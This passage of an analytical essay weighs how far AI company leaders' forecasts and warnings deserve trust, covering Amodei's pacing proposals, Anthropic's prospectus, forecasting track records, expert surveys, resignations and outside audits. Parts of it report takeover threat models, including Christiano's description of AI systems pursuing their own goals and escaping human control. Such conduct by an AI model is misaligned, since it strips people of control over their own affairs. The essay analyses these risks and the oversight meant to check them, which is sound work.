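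On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and pacing in general. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not get there first, that AI's benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that covered everyone. It's a good question, because such a pause would address only the first of Amodei's reasons.

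The speed limit is the most concrete part of the plan. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The company has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called this delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

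If each round of improvement takes three months, a 14-day wait would make it about 15% longer, while a 90-day wait would double it. A fixed wait also sets a minimum length for each round, however fast the AI becomes, so a 90-day wait would allow at most four rounds a year. By Ord's argument about generation time, a legal minimum would rule out runaway growth to infinity for as long as companies obeyed it, though a 14-day minimum would still allow up to 26 rounds a year.

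### How others responded

Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also promised to let in outside evaluators. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the full plan and that Musk named no policy. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Hassabis backed the proposal too. He had already said at Davos in January that a somewhat slower pace would be better for society.

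Governments were less willing to slow down. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook". But according to Amodei, a later White House accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators, and the United States set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Amodei partly answers him in his second essay, where he calls for laws and opposes letting companies use compliance as a shield against lawsuits. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei doesn't say who would check the officials with the power to stop AI development. Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, also argues that rules for companies with large legal teams would let those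 companies write the rules.

OpenAI had already slowed some of its work for safety reasons. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused reinforcement learning for about two weeks on the models it planned to release. In late September it held back a new model that had done badly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

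OpenAI's own figures show that a partial slowdown is hard to achieve. In August, it tightened security for Astra-class models, and within a week the computing power they used for reinforcement learning had fallen by 59%. Researchers then increased their use of computing power on other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. The restriction may well have made Astra safer to work on, but it hardly reduced the total computing power used for research. Limiting the overall pace would require a limit on total computing power or another input that companies can't redirect so easily.

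### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission on 1 June 2026, published it on 26 October and amended it on 2 November, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. The company amended the filing again on 10 November to announce that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

Anthropic's IPO prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people misuse AI systems or let them act with a high degree of autonomy, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic also told investors to expect economic disruption like that of previous technologies "but greater in magnitude". International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that the damages from a catastrophic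 incident could be too large for the company to insure, and that the prospectus contains about 94 pages of risks.

That number overstates how much Anthropic wrote about catastrophe, because the same pages cover competition, computing costs and local opposition to data centres. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi says he thinks the company played down the danger and mentioned existential risk only briefly. He finds the business plan more revealing. Anthropic calls it "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

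Pachocki gives the same reason for OpenAI's research. He considers self-improvement the only way to stay at the frontier, but doubts that the field as a whole should greatly accelerate the research. Each company is therefore pursuing self-improvement, which its leaders say could be dangerous to rush, because it expects the other to pursue it. That is why both ask for rules that bind everyone. thezvi took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone. A month later, Anthropic delayed its next model alone, though only by weeks.

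### Dissent inside the industry

Jensen Huang leads Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI. At a conference in Paris in June 2025, he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. Amodei had just predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. Huang expected jobs to change and productive firms to hire more people. He also argued that open development is safer, and accused Amodei of thinking AI so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed this.

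Huang believes AI will be powerful. He has called it the start of a new industrial revolution, and in March 2024 he said that within five years AI could do well on any test a person could take. He disagrees with Amodei about its dangers, its effect on jobs and who should build it.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, disagrees about the technology. He argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence, however large they become, because they have no proper model of the physical world and can't plan well. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest language models are trained on in text. He left Meta to start a company based on a different approach.

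LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate as a model writes. If each step has a probability e of going wrong, and no error can be undone, the chance of n steps without an error is

(1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1% per step, a model has a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps and almost no chance of getting through 1,000. But the formula assumes that the model never corrects itself. If it corrects 95% of its errors, the effective rate falls to 0.05%, and its chance of getting through 1,000 steps rises to about 61%. The computer-checked proofs of 2026 were millions of lines long, so this argument clearly fails where models can check their work. His point about the physical world has held up better, since models still do poorly at simple household tasks.

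Microsoft objects mainly to autonomy in AI. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, announced a team to build what he called "humanist superintelligence". He meant very capable systems for particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, that work within limits people set, and he rejected an unbounded system that acts largely on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend that people keep AI under control by limiting what it may do. But they expect slow change, whereas Suleyman told the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most office tasks within 12 to 18 months.

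### Where the leaders agree and where they don't

All these men, including Huang and LeCun, expect AI to become extremely powerful. Amodei, Altman, Hassabis, Musk and Suleyman expect much of the change by the early 2030s. LeCun disagrees about the timing because he thinks human-level AI needs methods that don't exist yet.

Developers agree much less about danger. Musk has put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small" but not zero, whereas Huang and LeCun consider talk of extinction badly exaggerated. Amodei and Pachocki are worried enough to want slower progress, though neither is asking for training to stop. Both prefer binding rules to voluntary restraint alone.

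Even developers who want to slow down haven't agreed on where AI research should end up. Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei as calling full recursive self-improvement, with no human involvement, "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". OpenAI also wants people to stay in charge, but it describes progress towards "aligned" recursive self-improvement as important to its mission and has set a date for building an automated AI researcher that would bring it closer.

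## How much weight the developers' word deserves

Someone's word is good evidence when they understand the subject, know something the listener doesn't, and would probably say something different if the claim were false. Developers meet the first two conditions when they describe their own models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that on 28 August 2026 OpenAI began training a model it called significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable released model. Only people inside the company could see how the new model was turning out.

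This advantage shrinks as forecasts look further ahead. Seeing next spring's model helps with a forecast for next year but hardly at all with one for 2035. The advantage is also smaller for questions about society than for questions about models, because how fast hospitals, courts and factories change depends on law, economics and habit, and developers learn little about those from training models.

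One small example is a forecasting survey for 2025, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes as a way to track something like the worldview of *AI 2027*. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the participants' combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

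### Statements that company heads would make anyway

Suppose someone thinks the transformative view is 30% likely, and then hears the head of an AI company support it. How much this should change their mind depends on how often company heads would make the same statement if the view were false. The probabilities in the first two columns are invented.

| Statement | Chance of hearing it if the view is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
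|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary prediction of enormous change | 95% | 70% | 1.36 | 37% |
| A statement that costs the speaker something | 40% | 10% | 4 | 63% |

The starting odds are 3 to 7, or 0.43. Multiplying them by 1.36 gives 0.58, a probability of about 37%, and multiplying the starting odds by 4 gives 1.71, or about 63%. Even if the view is true, company heads are less likely to make the statement that goes against their interests, but that statement is stronger evidence because they would hardly ever make it if the view were false.

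Several ordinary predictions, even taken together, are weaker evidence than one that goes against the speaker's interests. Five statements with a likelihood ratio of 1.36 each would raise a 30% belief to about 66% if they were independent. But Amodei, Altman, Hassabis, Musk and Suleyman see much the same evidence, compete for many of the same investors and know what the others have said, so the fifth prediction adds very little to the first.

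### Capital, recruits and rules

The 70% in the table reflects all the reasons a company head would have to predict enormous change even if it weren't coming. The most obvious reason is money. In September 2026, Nolan reported that Anthropic was aiming for a stock-market valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI for one of more than $1 trillion. OpenAI's target is about 20 times its annualised revenue, a valuation that makes sense only to investors who expect the company to grow enormously.

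Calling their technology historic also helps developers attract researchers, and a government that believes them may write rules that large companies can meet more easily than newcomers. Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of hype and of seeking such rules, and replies that the company has tried to put prudence before profit.

A motive doesn't make a statement false, and the doubters have motives too. Jensen Huang made his fortune from chips that would go unsold in a slowdown, and Yann LeCun's new company will do better if language models fall short of expectations.

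Widespread belief inside the companies partly reflects who joins them. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when machines could do most of the tasks people are paid for. Those at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than those at the two general conferences. Companies that set out to build human-level AI presumably attract similar people.

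Self-selection can produce near-unanimity without any private evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that 300 of 1,000 researchers hold the transformative view, and that 10% of them join a frontier developer but only 1% of the others do. The developer then employs 30 believers and 7 doubters, so 81% of its researchers hold a view that only 30% of the field shares. Staff also learn from what they see at work, and nobody has measured how much of their agreement comes from each source.

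### Whether the call to slow down goes against the companies' interest

A developer's call for slower progress seems to go against its financial interest, because investors pay for growth. Amodei published his on 12 September 2026, while Anthropic was preparing what KSL described as possibly the biggest initial public offering ever. A general limit on pace would also hurt the fastest-improving company most, and METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate.

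Yet developers may lose little by making such statements. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If all the companies slow down together, the leaders stay ahead and spend less on competing. A warning that AI could soon take over the internet also advertises how powerful the product is. The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus are even weaker evidence, because the company had to disclose serious risks regardless of how its leaders felt about them.

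In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) objects that Anthropic's concrete offer, a 14-day wait, is tiny. He calculates that if six more generations separate today's models from ones that nobody could stop, the waits would total 84 days. He compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who needs to stop the car but slows from 90 km/h to 85.

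On the same assumption, the legal minimum of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants would add 360 to 540 days, roughly the extra year or two he says could greatly reduce the risk. By Amodei's standard, the 14-day wait gives less than a quarter of the time needed. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop on its own and explain why, whatever its rivals do. The writer Scott Alexander has argued against that policy, and Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin have defended it.

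Häggström's criticism is stronger as a judgement of Anthropic's conduct than as a reason to think Amodei insincere. Someone who feared a disaster but expected rivals to carry on might also make a small offer and ask for a rule that binds everyone. A better reason for caution is that Anthropic can withdraw its promises, which makes them less of a commitment. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) notes that the company has removed an earlier pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks.

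The call to slow down seems to merit a likelihood ratio of about 2, which would raise a probability of 30% to 46%. Even that may be too high for the transformative view as a whole, because the call is decent evidence that Amodei believes progress is fast and dangerous but weak evidence about how quickly the rest of the economy will change.

### Forecasts that have come due

Developers' past forecasts provide a more direct test. The table includes a few whose dates have arrived, most of them collected in Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*.

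| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2024: AI will probably be smarter than any single person | 2025 | Mostly wrong |
| Altman, January 2025: agents may "join the workforce" and change companies' output | 2025 | Missed, except in programming |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Late, even at Anthropic |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | About right at Anthropic |
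| Julian Schrittwieser of Anthropic, 2025: models can work alone for eight-hour days | Mid-2026 | Right on METR's tasks at 50% success, but not on OpenAI's own work |
| OpenAI, October 2025: an intern-level research assistant is plausible | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| OpenAI, 2025: AI will make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028 | 2026 | Far too cautious in mathematics |

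Amodei's forecast about code is the best documented. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimates that AI wrote about half of the code Anthropic added to its shared software in October 2025, a month after the latest date the forecast allowed. The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, about the industry as a whole. Claude graded the forecast F and estimated that only 20% to 25% of the code in finished products came from AI.

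The forecast then came true at Anthropic within months. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted the head of the company's coding tool as putting the share of code written by AI at "pretty much 100%". A blogger who had saved the forecast to laugh at a year later guessed, when the year was up, that AI was probably writing more than 90% of all new lines of code (Daring Fireball, *Claim Chowder*, 2026). But the 90% milestone is less impressive than it sounds. Redwood Research's post guesses that engineers who reach it are less than twice as productive as before, because AI makes it easy to write code of little value.

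Amodei's handling of the missed forecast is more worrying than the miss itself. In October 2025 he told Salesforce's chief executive that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, and when pressed said it held on many teams but not uniformly. A Redwood Research post concludes that Amodei's offhand remarks deserve little trust, especially where he has an incentive to exaggerate, and that precise claims in Anthropic's formal documents deserve more. Its author is not sceptical about AI and puts the chance that misaligned AI takes over the world within ten years at about 20%.

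Altman's forecast about agents missed more clearly. Newport recounts in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that OpenAI's chief product officer promised agents that could fill in paperwork and book hotels. One of the resulting products, ChatGPT Agent, spent 14 minutes trying and failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu. Altman had written only that agents "may" join the workforce, which makes his forecast hard to call false but also less informative.

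OpenAI's research intern counts as a goal met, but as Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out, the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. Altman's original statement, as quoted by Engadget, didn't specify what an intern-level assistant would have to do. Some of the evidence also measures effort more than results. OpenAI reported that its agents put in 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* observes that this figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

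The last row of the table is evidence against the idea that developers always exaggerate. OpenAI expected only very small discoveries in 2026, but that October it released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

Taylor finds that forecasts for 2025 mostly overestimated AI, but warns that people who make striking near-term forecasts tend to be those who expect the most from it. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed the 18 months to October 2026 and compared whole groups of forecasters. He found that the public, superforecasters, AI experts and Todd himself had all expected too little progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

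Todd's rule of thumb is to multiply the time a developer says something will take by between one and three. OpenAI set its goal of an automated AI researcher for March 2028, which was 29 months away, so the rule gives a range from March 2028 to early 2033. The rule may not hold for such a long forecast or for a task that depends heavily on judgement, but it is a better guide than taking the date at face value or dismissing it. It does not apply to forecasts about society, where developers have a much thinner record.

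### Surveys and superforecasters

Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, have less to gain from an AI boom. Their record on AI is worse than the developers'. In a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, superforecasters and experts gave probabilities for results that AI later achieved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports these figures:

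| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected too much progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain the low numbers. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend on the tournament's 38 resolved questions, partly because many questions involved quantities that change slowly. This is a reason to trust measured trends over anybody's word. But accuracy on these questions had no clear relation to what participants believed about existential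 risk, so the results can't show whose fears about AI are reasonable.

AI has also progressed faster than the institute's newer panel expected. In November 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reported that experts saw a 60% chance of AI solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. A year later, AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

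The panel answered broader questions in April and May 2026, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) summarises. One question used a scale from the statistician Nate Silver that ranks technologies by their effect on society.

| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| By 2040, AI matters about as much as electricity | 35% | 34% |
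| By 2040, about as much as agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| By 2040, about as much as the rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |
| Median date for AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |

The transformative view corresponds roughly to the second and third rows, since Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone put the agricultural and industrial revolutions at the same level. Experts therefore gave it a probability of about 35% by 2040, and superforecasters a little under 32%. They gave about the same probability to the normal-technology view, that AI will be something like electricity. So people with less at stake than the developers take the transformative view seriously, though they don't think it likely.

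Those numbers are probably too low by now. The experts had raised their average estimate on Silver's scale since the summer of 2025, and the superforecasters had raised theirs about twice as much. They also answered before the autumn's mathematical results. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, but it may already do so if the 80% horizon is about a fifth of METR's latest 50% figure.

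The panel's date for AGI looks oddly late compared with its other answers. This is partly because the definition requires a system to beat 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Like Karnofsky, the panel seems to think AI could transform society without meeting that standard.

AI researchers are less reliable at predicting when AI will surpass humans than their expertise suggests. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee describe a 2016 survey that asked when machines would outperform people at every task and at every job, in questions worded to be logically equivalent. The median answers were 45 years and 120 years, respectively. When researchers answered similar questions in 2023, their answers were 2047 and 2116, and the first date was 13 years earlier than in 2022. Their estimates of danger also depend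 on wording. Nolan notes that in a 2022 survey, researchers typically put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5% when asked about AI in general, but at 10% when asked about losing control of AI, which is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome.

### Hinton and Christiano

In November 2026, Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that a president could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. Christiano helped invent the training technique that made ChatGPT possible and later ran safety work at the US government's main AI agency, so he is unusually competent on the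 technical side of the question.

"High risk" can mean that a takeover is less likely than not. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three. His comparison with a coin flip applied only to a world that builds AI in the fastest and easiest way possible. He also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Since cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada, that implies at least a 20% chance of dying this way. He said that much of the risk lies beyond the three-year period.

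Christiano sits on the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI, and on the committee that makes the final decision on releasing its models. He spoke only for himself, and his warning is unlikely to have helped OpenAI's business. But he also runs a non-profit that works on alignment. Infobae repeats Gizmodo's remark that urgency helps some safety organisations raise money, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to treat that as the whole explanation.

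Much of his evidence was the same as everyone else's. He cited METR's study of Anthropic, the benchmark of freelance projects and the mathematical results of October, which together led him to raise the chance of sustained acceleration from 50% to about two thirds. Anyone who has already counted those trends should treat his warning as an expert's reading of them and not count them again. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he also said there was no evidence that progress would slow within four years. That goes too far, because projections of electricity supply and investment point to slower growth in computing before 2030.

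Geoffrey Hinton's latest warning is even less independent, because it repeats Christiano's estimate. Hinton had been telling people that AI might become more intelligent than humans within ten years. Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026) reports that he then heard Christiano give an estimate of 18 months, found it terrifying, and planned to tell the leaders of the European Union.

Hinton has put the chance that AI escapes human control and wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. Jensen Huang dismissed a 10% figure from Hinton as "not grounded on science". Christiano partly agrees with Huang. He said that no quantitative model or set of comparable past events exists and that any number is a subjective opinion, though this applies equally to a number close to zero.

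### Staff who resigned and colleagues who stayed

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to The Indian Express' *‘Gambling with our lives’*, he denied that talk of danger was a marketing stunt. He said many executives and senior researchers try to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. His account is evidence against the theory that the companies are inventing the danger to impress investors, because in that case insiders should be calmer in private than in public.

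Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic supported him. Nolan reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Publicly criticizing an employer's plans weeks before the company hopes to sell shares comes closer to a statement against the speaker's own interest than anything in a chief executive's essay.

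A few resignations are still a small sample. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, mentions one other, by the safety researcher Joe Benton, who left to evaluate AI from outside. A company with several thousand employees could have two such departures even if only one person in a thousand were alarmed enough to leave, and employees who are content to stay don't announce it.

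A letter from July is harder to dismiss. The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) reported more than 1,100 signatories at the leading AI companies, while Nolan put the number at more than 1,300. But the signatories asked the US government to support a way to pace AI development deliberately, which a person might want without expecting transformation or disaster soon. All this makes it hard to believe the fear is an act, but sincere people who work together and read the same evidence can share the same mistake.

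### What outside audits add

An audit lets someone with less at stake see private information, so it can catch honest mistakes. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from its model automating research was very low. But METR found the report's evidence inadequate and based its own conclusion partly on tests and experience since the model's release. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. So even formal documents, which Redwood Research rightly trusts more than interviews, need checking.

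Amodei's remark about code overstated how far AI had come, while Anthropic's August risk report, by METR's account, understated how fast its research was accelerating. Amodei was talking to another executive and had reason to make progress sound fast. Anthropic was explaining why its models were safe and had reason to make progress sound slow, though neither case proves an intention to mislead.

To see what an audit is worth, suppose an outsider gives a 30% chance to a company's claim that its progress has doubled (again, the numbers are invented):

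| Evidence | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company makes the claim | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| An auditor with full access confirms it | 80% | 10% | 77% |
| An auditor who sees only what the company selects confirms it | 80% | 25% | 58% |

Access therefore matters a great deal. Amodei compares the embedded evaluators in his plan to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. They would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff had such access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations that let it redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

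Auditors can check what a model does now and how quickly it has improved. They can't inspect records of the economy of 2035, so they can't support developers' forecasts about society in the same way. The technical forecasts could be easier to score, however. Redwood Research wants Anthropic to publish predictions for the next three to 12 months with clear criteria for judging them. For its March 2028 goal, OpenAI could agree with its outside assessors well in advance on what an automated AI researcher must be able to do.
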